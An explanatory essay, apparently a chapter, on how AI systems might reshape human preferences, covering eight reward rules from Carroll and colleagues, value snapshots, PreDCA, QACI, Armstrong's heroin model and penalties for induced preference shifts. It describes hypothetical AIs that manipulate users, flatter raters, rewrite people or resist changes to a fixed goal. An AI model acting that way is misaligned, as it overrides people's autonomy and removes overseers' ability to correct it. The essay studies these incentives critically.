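Friends change one another's values all the time, and hardly anyone objects, partly because the influence goes both ways. A woman who takes up her friend's politics may also talk him out of his worst ideas, and both of them know other people who disagree. An AI that talks to 100 million people can influence all of them, but each person has almost no influence on it. It may also know a great deal about a user who knows very little about it or its owner. What designers call mutual adaptation could therefore consist almost entirely of people adapting to the AI.

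Ammann's criterion handles this imbalance better than approval does, because it depends on whether people can still change course. Someone whose school, job and social life all run through one assistant may approve of everything it does, but she would still find it very hard to stop using it and might have nobody to ask whether she should.

If one AI shaped the values of nearly everybody, it would also shape those of the philosophers, judges and officials who might have assessed the change. Everyone would sincerely report that humanity had made moral progress, whether or not it had. Telling the difference would take people the AI had not influenced. People who leave a cult usually have relatives and strangers outside who never shared its beliefs, but after influence on this scale there might be no such outsiders.

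The result would be value lock-in, even though nobody had forbidden anyone to change their mind. Designers who feared manipulation could cause lock-in more directly, by having an AI hold everyone to the values they had when it was switched on. In the past, rulers who wanted to make their values permanent grew old or lost wars, and their successors often had other ideas. An AI needn't age, and if it were powerful enough, no rival could defeat it.

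Suppose there is a one in five chance each century that people discover a serious mistake in today's values. The chance of at least one such discovery in five centuries is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The one in five figure is invented, but anyone who accepts a similar figure should expect that locking in today's values would make some serious mistake permanent. A bad change that people can later reverse usually does less harm. This is a good reason to care more about whether a change leaves people able to reconsider than about whether they like its result.

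A rule that changes to values must be reversible has limits, though. Few people would want their descendants to keep the option of bringing back slavery, and many constitutions make some principles very hard to amend. People who can change their minds also may not want to keep that ability. A society might debate freely for a hundred years, decide that it had debated enough, and ask its AI to make its values permanent. By Ammann's account, the decision could be legitimate, but carrying it out would still be an error because it would deny the same freedom to everyone born later.

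## Which version of a person's preferences an AI should serve

An AI scored on how well it satisfies people's preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences. A better scoring rule might remove this incentive, which could spare designers from having to judge which changes are acceptable. To write such a rule, designers have to decide whether the AI should satisfy a person's past, present or future preferences.

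Suppose Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant has to follow one request or the other, and it may have helped to change her mind. If soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her. Alice would end up truly content, but her earlier self would be horrified.

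Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to introduce a comparison of eight scoring rules, which they call notions of alignment.

### Preferences that the AI can change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the world is in some state, the AI chooses an action, and the action affects which state comes next. A fixed reward function scores every step, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

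In the dynamic-reward version that Carroll and colleagues propose, the person's reward function can change too. At each step the person is in a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how they would score the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's action can move the person from one θ to another. The same action can therefore have several scores, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

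Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's score | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob's score | +100 | −100 |

Each Bob has preferences about every step, including those when he is the other Bob. Ordinary Bob wouldn't want to see the theories even if he came to believe them, and converted Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them. In this example, each step is a day and the system runs for ten days, starting with ordinary Bob.

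Treating Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world would let us keep using an ordinary Markov decision process, but we would still have to choose which version of Bob's scores to count. The obvious choice, Bob as he is on each day, is one of the eight rules, and it does badly.

### Eight rules for Bob

| Rule | Whose preferences judge | Total if the system never shows the theories | Total if it shows them daily | What it does |
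|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | 100 | 800 | Converts him |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, but the system may not alter him | 100 | Forbidden | Nothing |
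| Myopic reward | Bob as he is today, counting today only | 10 | −100 | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designers choose | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob he could become | 100 and −1,000 | −1,000 and 1,000 | Nothing |

Real-time reward scores each day by the preferences Bob has that day, which sounds fair. The system loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time follow roughly this rule, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

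The total of 800 shows that Bob is better off converted only if a point means the same to both Bobs. If ordinary Bob instead gave 5 points a day to inaction and 0 to the theories, while converted Bob gave 25 and 20, both would prefer inaction. The system would still convert him, because showing the theories for nine days and then stopping would earn 185 points, compared with 50 for doing nothing. A defender of the system might say that ordinary Bob would have given conversion a far lower score if he truly minded it. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

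Final reward relies on hindsight, which often improves people's judgement, but the system determines which version of the person looks back. Even if the system runs for a single day, converting Bob earns it 100 instead of 10. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is somewhat similar. A rater reads a whole reply before judging it, so a chatbot can score higher by winning the rater over with flattery or by hiding information.

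Initial reward ignores any change in Bob, so the system has nothing to gain from converting him if he starts out as ordinary Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, initial reward makes it show him the theories every day, and convert him again if he loses his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month what he wants wouldn't necessarily help, because converted Bob would ask to stay as he is.

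Initial reward can even favour moving people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate the life once he was living it. If outcomes are judged by his original ambition, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score every day of that life at −10.

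Natural shifts reward avoids some of the lock-in. Without the system, a converted Bob would recover after a day, so the system would show him the theories once, while he still wanted them, and then stop. It would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Natural shifts reward also doesn't reward the system for helping people become better than they would have become without it. If Bob's friends would have converted him anyway, the system would serve his preferences as a conspiracy theorist.

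Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This rules out converting Bob and would also rule out an AI tutor whose lessons made a pupil care about history. In most of the paper's examples, the best policy under this rule was to do nothing.

With a myopic reward, the system doesn't convert ordinary Bob, because it doesn't consider the nine days of high reward that would follow. But it would keep showing the theories to a Bob who was already converted, and a system that can't plan ahead is also less useful.

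Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right version of the person to serve, and ordinary Bob seems a good choice. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an example of this approach, with an idealised self as the judge. Methods that try to correct for people's biases are also examples. But the rule gives designers no help in choosing a version. For example, if they decide that Derek's ambition represents the true Derek, they will make him miserable.

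Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit influence only when it is clearly welcome. A policy π qualifies if every reachable version of the person gives it at least as high an expected total as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

If several policies qualify, the AI picks one for which no other qualifying policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Each day of conspiracy theories leaves ordinary Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so his objection is enough to stop them.

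This rule does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor now, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may persuade Taylor to take up either career.

But ParetoUD also gives a veto to versions of a person that may never exist. Suppose the system could block conspiracy theories that reach Bob from elsewhere. Ordinary Bob would score blocking them at +20 a day, and converted Bob would score it at −150. Converted Bob prefers inaction, which he scores at −100, so the system may not block the theories, even though Bob has never been converted and blocking them might have prevented his conversion.

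### How far ahead the AI plans

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps whose rewards an AI adds up when it chooses a policy. Under real-time reward, converting Bob earns 0 points over two days, while inaction earns 20. Over three days, converting him earns 100 and inaction earns 30. A system that planned only two days ahead would therefore leave him alone. Short horizons also stop a system from learning slow forms of influence, because it never considers enough steps to discover them.

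Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the AI can change a person only once and irreversibly. Suppose the AI can get a higher long-run average reward by changing her than by leaving her as she is. Then, under real-time reward, changing her is always the best policy if the horizon is long enough, however much reward the AI loses at first.

Short horizons have the opposite problem, because they leave out long-term harms. A system that considers only the next click will use a misleading headline, even though readers will trust the site less afterwards. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for getting users addicted.

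There may be no safe horizon in between, either. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total than inaction only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. An engineer who tested the system at 5 steps and at 20 would find no incentive to influence at either length.

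It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked videos one at a time, but it chose each one for its effect on how long the user would watch in the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would have chosen. Real recommenders only roughly fit these assumptions, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in practice.

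### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and once energetic she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for days when she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people who would protect ordinary Bob from conversion would side with the energetic Diana, although one could argue that the tired Diana has a right to stay on the couch. If it is right to leave Bob alone and right to nudge Diana, any rule that uses only the numbers must get at least one of the two cases wrong.

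One objection is that the numbers leave out important facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in a setting as varied as social media. The objection also brings back the problem the scoring rule was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide which facts determine whether a change is acceptable.

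The model also omits how a change comes about. Its reward functions score what the AI does, but they can't directly score the move from one cognitive state to another, so the model can't easily represent the difference between Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz, and Elsa, whose cult used drugs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the model so that people can judge the changes directly.

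Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD also depend on what counts as doing nothing, but a news recommender has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A company could just as easily treat its current feed as inaction, and its system would then pass the test by being no worse than that feed.

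Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either can lead to undesirable influence or is too cautious, often so cautious that it allows only inaction. They say this suggests that a straightforward solution may not exist, though they don't prove it. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people, and someone might still find a rule that works. On the other hand, they found these problems even while assuming that designers know what every version of a person wants and how the AI's actions would change those wants, and real designers know much less.

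They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. An AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. But a friend who gives bad advice usually affects only one person, and no training process rewards him for it.

### Extensions since 2024

Researchers increasingly question the assumption that designers know people's preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that researchers usually collect moral preferences in a single session, which can't reveal whether those preferences are stable. Someone who answers the same question differently a month later may have changed her mind, or she may have been careless. An AI that treats every new answer as a change of mind will act on her mistakes, but if it dismisses all of them as noise, it will keep serving views she has abandoned. Repeated surveys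 help distinguish changes of mind from careless answers, but they don't show whether an AI caused the change.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours fitting models to individuals but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually builds its own objectives into a user's preferences and then appears to serve the user. This would score well under both real-time and final reward. Personalisation could make preference laundering easier, because a system that knows each user well can learn which ones are like Bob and how to convert them. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it.

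Tomašev and colleagues extend the problem from one user to a whole population, in which people influence one another and their surroundings change. They find that assistants can hold people to outdated values. This resembles the lock-in under initial reward, but it also has a social cost, since a person who fails to adapt affects her neighbours too. Kanwal and Tran would regulate how AI influences the development of preferences. This avoids having to choose which of the two Bobs to satisfy, but somebody still has to set the limits on that influence.

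Some researchers doubt that preferences are the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, challenges the practice of aligning AI with preferences. His group's model could in principle include other targets, such as a person's well-being or a society's norms, but these can change too.

### Choosing for a changing self

Philosophers faced this problem before anyone built a recommender system, because people make decisions that will change what they value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values should guide such a decision. He explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he had a practical reason to ask, because he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child.

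Pettigrew treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and decides by a weighted average of what they value. In Bob's case, this method gives ordinary Bob a weight of w and converted Bob a weight of 1 − w. Over ten days, inaction is then worth 100w − 1,000(1 − w), and daily conspiracy theories are worth −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w). Inaction scores higher only if w is more than about 0.65, so with equal weights the system would convert him.

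So the answer depends on the weights, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that Pettigrew's account makes clear how to choose them for a series of decisions. If a person reconsiders the weights at every step, even reasonable choices can add up to an inconsistent plan.

Pettigrew has also examined when it is legitimate to nudge someone, meaning to steer their choice without forcing it. One test holds that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the concern that some nudges change people's values, and that people may approve of these nudges only because their values changed. Final reward has the same problem. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew proposes instead that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial. ParetoUD extends this condition to every self the AI could produce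 over a long series of actions.

Unlike the system, Pettigrew will live with the result when he weighs his present self against the parent he might become. He gains nothing by making either self easier to please, whereas the system might gain a great deal. If each Bob's weight depended on how many days he existed, the system could convert Bob on the first day, and the converted Bob would have nine-tenths of the weight.

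## Fixing the target to people as they were before the AI acted

The initial-reward rule scored everything by Bob's preferences at the start, so the system no longer had a reason to convert him. Designers could apply the same idea to everyone by defining human values as the values people held at a time the AI can't affect.

Fixing the target in this way is the most direct safeguard against an AI that changes people to suit itself. One version is a claim in moral philosophy about what the word "right" refers to. The others are technical proposals that specify where in the past an AI should look for its goal.

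### What "right" refers to

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an AI given the instruction "Do what I want." Its score rises with how strongly its programmer wants what he gets, so it has an incentive to change what he wants. If he wants something hard to make, the AI will rewrite him to crave something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and then supply plenty of them.

Yudkowsky argues that patches don't fix this. If the strength of the programmer's desire no longer matters, the AI still gains by giving him a desire it is certain to satisfy. If it isn't allowed to modify him at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If designers forbid particular methods, the AI has a reason to look for others.

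Yudkowsky thinks the AI is answering the wrong question, and compares two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, one works out what 2 + 3 is. The other works out what it will itself display when someone presses 2 + 3, so whatever it displays is the correct answer to its question, even 7. He thinks people are like the first calculator. A woman who wonders what is right is asking something like how to keep her friends from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, along with a thousand other things, and not what she will end up deciding.

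Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* develops this with the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder 12-year-olds. It argues that taking the pill wouldn't make the murders right, just as a pill that made you count seven apples when there were six wouldn't add an apple. On this view, "right" refers to the result of a very complicated calculation, and changing someone's brain only makes them do a different calculation.

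An AI can only find out which calculation people mean by studying their minds. In Arbital's account, tampering with those minds still doesn't change the right answer, because the AI uses them only to learn the question. Similarly, you have to read a sum on a sheet of paper to know what it is, but if someone later changes a 3 to a 9, the answer to the original sum stays the same. Arbital treats what is right as fixed in this way for each person at each moment.

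The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky what happens when a person's preferences change. Ord imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that the question of what Mary should do already includes how she would respond to arguments, so hearing them would be progress by her own standard. In his view, an AI that reprogrammed her instead would harm her, and she would then act on something other than "should".

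The standard is therefore less rigid than a list of Mary's present opinions, but somebody has to decide what counts as an argument. Yudkowsky approves of learning a fact and disapproves of being drugged, but he also wrote that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and wouldn't trust some others to tell him true facts.

This account explains well why changing people's minds about murder wouldn't make murder right, but it doesn't make their minds any harder to change. It also ties the standard to a person at a particular moment, so if the ministry has already raised Anna to prize obedience, her standard is the one the ministry gave her. A reader of Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Meaning of Right* objected that CEV protects against any specific person's wish to kill, but not in general.

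### Value snapshots

In a late comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a reader wrote that Yudkowsky had overlooked an easy fix. Designers could define human values by things that happened before the AI started running, so that it couldn't satisfy its goal by modifying people. Such a definition is a value snapshot, a record or definition of human values fixed at a date before the AI could affect them.

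An AI may be able to correct a mistake about people's past values if its target is a definition of those values rather than a record of them. Suppose a survey on 1 January 2030 finds that 60% of people value privacy above convenience, but many of them misread the question and the true figure is 45%. An AI whose goal is to satisfy the survey will always act on the wrong figure. If its goal is instead to satisfy whatever people really valued on that date, the survey is only evidence, and the AI might discover the error from how people behaved in 2029. Neither AI changes its goal if the true figure later falls to 20%, whether through persuasion or for some other reason.

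A snapshot removes the incentive to make people easier to satisfy, but the AI may have other reasons to change them. If the people of 2030 wanted their descendants to share their religion, an AI serving them would have a reason to convert the descendants. Similarly, the initial-reward rule made the system restore a belief Bob had lost.

Another commenter suggested a more flexible version. People would want the AI to follow their later wishes, unless it had tampered with them to produce those wishes. An AI that served people as they were at the start would therefore also take account of their later wishes. This seems closer to what most people would choose, but the AI would again have to distinguish tampering from growth.

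### PreDCA

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a protocol, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), in which an AI finds its own snapshot of people as they were before it acted. The AI builds a model of the world, including the past, and searches it for the people it should serve. It has no survey to read, and people have no button with which to reward it.

It does this with a theory Kosoy calls infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the AI has hypotheses about both the physical world and what every possible program would output. To test whether a program is running somewhere, the AI checks whether the world would look different if that program had given a different output. A person's mind counts as a program, so the AI can in principle detect people in its model of the world.

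The protocol then proceeds in three steps:

1. The AI lists its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. They include the engineer who started it, but perhaps also her cat, which might have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens who might have invaded the Earth long ago.
2. It narrows the list to the people it should serve. For example, it might keep only agents that could affect it very quickly, as people in the same room can, and that fit a rough scientific model of a human mind.
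3. It infers what those people's goals were before it started running, and pursues them.

To infer a goal, the AI considers how well a person's behaviour serves each possible goal U and how simple that goal is:

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy serves U at least as well)

Here K(U) is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of U. Suppose a shopper chooses from 16 kinds of fruit and vegetables, eight of them red, and always takes a red one. She might want red things, or she might want exactly the list of items she took. Each item adds 4 bits to the list, and a random shopper would match it one time in 16, so the better fit exactly cancels the penalty for the longer description. A preference for red might take 10 bits to describe however long she shops, and each red item doubles its likelihood relative to the list. After four items the list is still 64 times more likely, but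 after twenty the preference for red is about 1,000 times more likely.

The target is the person's program as it was before the AI started, so the AI couldn't change the target even by taking the person apart. If the protocol worked, it would remove the incentive that the AI in Yudkowsky's example had.

Yudkowsky was doubtful, replying that if humans had a utility function, a single consistent scoring of outcomes, and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need CEV. He considers it very hard to infer what people want in situations far outside their experience, especially since no observation directly shows the right answer. Kosoy thinks the problem is tractable because the AI infers a whole program, which would also determine how the person would act in unfamiliar situations.

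The method also attributes to people whatever goals their behaviour serves well, so a man who puts off seeing a doctor every year might appear to value not seeing doctors. Supporters expect the preference for simple goals to filter out such weaknesses, but a weakness can be simple too. Kosoy's protocol has to prevent the AI from concluding that it is in a simulation and that its real user is whoever runs the simulation. Because the protocol looks for people close to the AI, the AI could end up serving a few engineers unless the designers extend the protocol to a larger group and choose how to weight the members.

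Kosoy has since renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes the protocol as "hypothesized", and the mathematics it depends on is still incomplete. In a later note on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she calls PreDCA the most promising direction she knows for solving alignment. She also describes what she considers the strongest objection to the underlying theory, which is that its "monotonicity principle" implies that running one more program can never make the world worse. Most people would disagree if the program were a mind in agony. Kosoy writes that every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange.

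One reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* guesses that, given enough time, researchers could prove some variant of the protocol to be aligned, subject to assumptions about human psychology. The result would depend heavily on those assumptions, because a proof can't show that the formula for inferring goals finds what people really value. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists the protocol as one candidate approach for her small research group. The page requests money to hire a third researcher, and it raised nothing.

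### QACI

In 2022, alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which relies on what a particular person would have answered in the past. Because that person can state her goals, QACI doesn't have to infer them from her behaviour.

Suppose a programmer saves a file of random data on Monday and another file on Friday, before anyone starts the AI. The AI uses the random data to locate the Monday file in its model of the past. It then considers what the Friday file would have contained if the Monday file had instead held a question, such as what goal a superintelligence should have. The AI adopts the goal she would have written by Friday. It can't rerun the week exactly, so it acts on its best estimate of her answer, which it improves as it learns more.

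Five days is a short time to decide the future of humanity, so the programmer may answer with notes and a new question, which the AI then imagines putting into the Monday file. Seventy-three such rounds would give her a year of thought. Each round starts with the programmer as she was on Monday, reading the notes, whereas in Yudkowsky's extrapolation each round continues with the person as changed by the previous one. Restarting limits how far she can drift, though bad notes could still mislead her every time.

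The AI can't influence her answer by changing anyone now, since the week is over. It also doesn't choose her questions, so it can't manipulate her with a cleverly worded one. But the plan assumes that she would stay sane and honest after reading that she was only a hypothetical version of herself. It also assumes that one person, or a small group, can be trusted to ask what everyone else wants, and a ministry could control the result just by choosing the programmer.

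Leake's 2023 mathematical specification of QACI defines how to locate the files and what it means to replace one. Engineers would still need to build an AI that reliably pursues a goal written as mathematics and find a usable way for it to estimate the answer.

### The heroin model

Treating a person's values as a fact about the past doesn't by itself prevent an AI from changing her. In *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes an AI that treats human preferences as a settled historical fact and still has a reason to force heroin on someone. Under the AI's own model, its learning is uninfluenceable because its actions can't change the fact it is learning about.

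The AI can force heroin on a person or leave him alone. He can then react in five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. He will desperately seek more if the AI forces it on him, and mildly avoid it otherwise.

The AI considers five simple preferences, from strongly liking heroin to strongly disliking it. It also considers compound ones, in which what he wants depends on what the AI does. There are 25 possibilities in all, including these four:

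| What the person might prefer | Score if the AI forces heroin on him | Score if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislikes heroin | −2 | +2 |
| Mildly dislikes heroin | −1 | +1 |
| Strongly likes heroin | +2 | −2 |
| Strongly likes it after a forced dose, otherwise mildly dislikes it | +2 | +1 |

At first the AI knows little about people. It gives a probability of 45% to a strong dislike and 45% to a mild one, and shares the remaining 10% among the other possibilities. Even if all of that 10% went to a strong liking, forcing heroin on him would score

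0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

By the same reasoning, leaving him alone would score at least +1.15, so the AI leaves him alone.

Now suppose the AI learns, before it acts, exactly how he would react in each case. It assumes he is rational, meaning his actions always fit his preferences. Only the compound preference in the last row fits both reactions. Forcing heroin on him now scores 2 and leaving him alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on him, and behaves worse than it did when it knew less about him.

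The mistake is assuming that he is rational. As Armstrong describes it, forced heroin actually overwrites the man's preferences, so his craving is no evidence of what he wanted before. An AI that assumed this would learn only from his mild avoidance. Under the remaining possibilities, forcing heroin on him would score at most about −0.45, compared with +1 for leaving him alone.

The AI can't learn which assumption is correct by observing the man. There are 25 combinations of reactions and 25 possible preferences, one to fit each, so the AI can interpret whatever he does as rational. It could predict him perfectly and never discover its mistake. Someone has to tell it which reactions express what a person wants and which show that something has overridden what they want.

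A commenter raised a good objection. If we subtract 1,000 from the compound preference in the table for everything that happens after a forced dose, the man would still seek heroin just as desperately, because the subtraction lowers all his options equally. But forcing it on him would now score −998. Both versions predict the same behaviour, so the evidence doesn't favour either, and the AI's choice depends on which one it considered more likely at the start.

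The commenter then supposed that heroin always came with some event that the man could cause or prevent. If he tried to prevent the event, the AI could infer that he preferred life without heroin. If he tried neither to cause nor to prevent it, the AI should conclude that both lives were about equally good for him, and it would have no reason to choose heroin.

Armstrong agreed that an AI needs some way to put the two scores on a common scale. He said he had originally treated the strength of the man's craving as a sign of how rewarding he found heroin. The commenter asked why it wasn't a sign of how miserable he was without it, and Armstrong conceded this was a good point. But he still thought such an AI would control people through their cravings. It could offer an addict heroin for saying that his true goal was whatever the AI chose, and then treat the answer as honest.

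The objection weakens the claim that an AI of this kind will drug people, because the calculation depends on a scale that the man's behaviour doesn't determine. But it doesn't restore the safeguard, because if the scale comes from the designers' assumptions, a bad assumption can still make the AI prefer to change people, and the AI won't recognise this as manipulation.

Designers also cannot exclude every preference that depends on what the AI does. Another commenter pointed out that the mathematics of the heroin case would be the same if the AI gave someone a sock and he then wanted a second one. A snapshot of a man who has never taken heroin could include that he would crave it after a dose, just as it could include that he would want a second sock. PreDCA faces a similar difficulty. The man's craving is part of how his original program behaves if heroin counts as an input, but it belongs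 to a different program if heroin counts as rewriting the original. Someone has to define the difference between an input and a rewrite before the AI can rely on it.

### What a fixed date costs

Other influences will have shaped people's values before any one AI starts running. A snapshot of those values from 2030 would include any changes that governments, recommender systems and chatbots had already made to them. Choosing an earlier date leads to the regress described for Dr Evil's copies, and it leaves the AI with less evidence about what people wanted.

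That evidence is incomplete in any case, because an AI can't observe the past directly and has to work from photographs, purchases, messages and memories. One reader of Kosoy's proposal worried that someone could erase this evidence or plant false evidence. Her defenders expect a very capable AI to find enough other traces to reconstruct what happened, but the reader doubted that it could if someone destroyed a great deal at once. A government that wants the AI to reach a particular answer could gain a lot by editing the archives, even though an AI whose goal is the true answer gains nothing by deceiving itself.

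Better records also wouldn't help with questions the people of 2030 hadn't settled, such as how to treat a billion digital workers.

People alive later may reject the standard altogether. Suppose an AI follows the values of 2030, and by 2090 nearly everyone finds some of them repugnant. Their objections would matter to the AI only as evidence of what people valued in 2030, or because the people of 2030 wanted it to listen to their descendants. Because its goal is fixed, the AI might also have good reason to resist attempts to change it.

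In the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Tom McCabe asked what an AI should do if somebody reprogrammed everyone to enjoy killing and being killed. It could stop them by force, change them back, or accept their new values. One reader wanted the AI to restore the old values and would not take murder-lovers' arguments seriously. McCabe replied that a visitor from 1800 might dismiss modern arguments against slavery in the same way. A standard fixed to people's earlier values would protect them from the reprogramming, but one fixed in 1800 might also have protected slavery.

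Yudkowsky's version is meant to avoid this by including how people would respond to facts and arguments. An AI that started from the people of 1800 could work out that many of them would come to reject slavery. But it would have to predict this change, because waiting to see what people decided would let later minds affect its goal. If it predicted that people would still accept slavery, the objections of people in 1900 wouldn't automatically correct it.

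The AI could use later people's conclusions as evidence without making their approval its goal. If people in 2090 had thought freely about a question, their conclusion might be a good guide to what the people of 2030 would have concluded. But by then the AI would have influenced them for sixty years, so it would have to judge which of their conclusions came from reflection and which from its influence. The heroin model shows why it can't learn to make that judgement just by watching how people behave.

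## Limiting how AI may influence people

Designers who can't settle what an AI should ultimately pursue can still restrict what it does to people. Similarly, hospitals don't need a theory of what makes a life go well to forbid doctors from pressuring patients. Because these restrictions apply to the AI's conduct, they could protect people even if its goal is incomplete or slightly wrong. But many of them require some idea of how people would have developed without the AI.

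### Penalising changes in preferences

A company that releases a new recommender to millions of people to see how it changes them may find out only after the damage is done. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting the changes before release. They use records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose to train a model that infers each user's preferences and how those preferences develop. The company can then test the new recommender on simulated users.

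The second part of the method gives the recommender less credit for serving preferences that it created itself. If a user chooses item x, the recommender's score is

r(x, now) + a · r(x, start) + b · r(x, random)

Here r is how much the item engages someone with the given preferences. The first term uses the user's present preferences, the second uses those she started with, and the third uses those she would have developed if the recommender had shown her random items. The weights a and b set the strength of the penalty. A system that turns a gardener into a conspiracy theorist still scores well on the first term because its items engage her now, but it scores badly on the other two because the same items would have bored her as a gardener.

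Carroll and colleagues use the random recommender as a rough stand-in for natural change. Ideally they would compare the user with someone who could see everything available and choose freely, but nobody has data on such a person. They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. The table shows average totals when the system had perfect information about how users change.

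| Recommender | Judged by present preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked well in this test. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. When the experimenters had to rely on their learned model of users, it still ranked the systems in the right order, but it overestimated the worst one, the long-term recommender without a penalty, giving it a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

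Some harmful changes would still get through. With equal weights, a change that adds 3 points of present engagement and loses 1 point on each of the other measures still raises the total. A random feed also isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever is on the site. If 70% of the videos are angry political rants, a random feed will be 70% rants, and any resulting change in users will count as natural. The penalty can also discourage good changes that a random feed would rarely produce, such as Daniel's love of jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They also warn that real people change in more complicated ways than their simulated users do.

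### Ignoring gains that come from changing someone

Another method makes changing people worthless to the AI instead of costly. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A recommendation can lead to clicks by two routes:

recommendation → what the user sees → clicks

recommendation → the user's preferences → later clicks

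An ordinary long-term system adds up the clicks from both. A path-specific objective counts only the first route, by scoring each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action:

score(a) = U(a, Z₀)

Here a is the action, Z₀ is the user's preferences under the default, and U is the total reward. Suppose an angry political video earns 2 clicks now and 5 more later because it makes the user angrier, while a gardening video earns 4 clicks now and doesn't change her. An ordinary system shows the angry video because it earns 7 clicks in total. A system with a path-specific objective leaves out the 5 clicks that come from changing the user, so it shows the gardening video.

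Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a man standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates as if he will stay where he is, so it has nothing to gain from pushing him and takes the long route.

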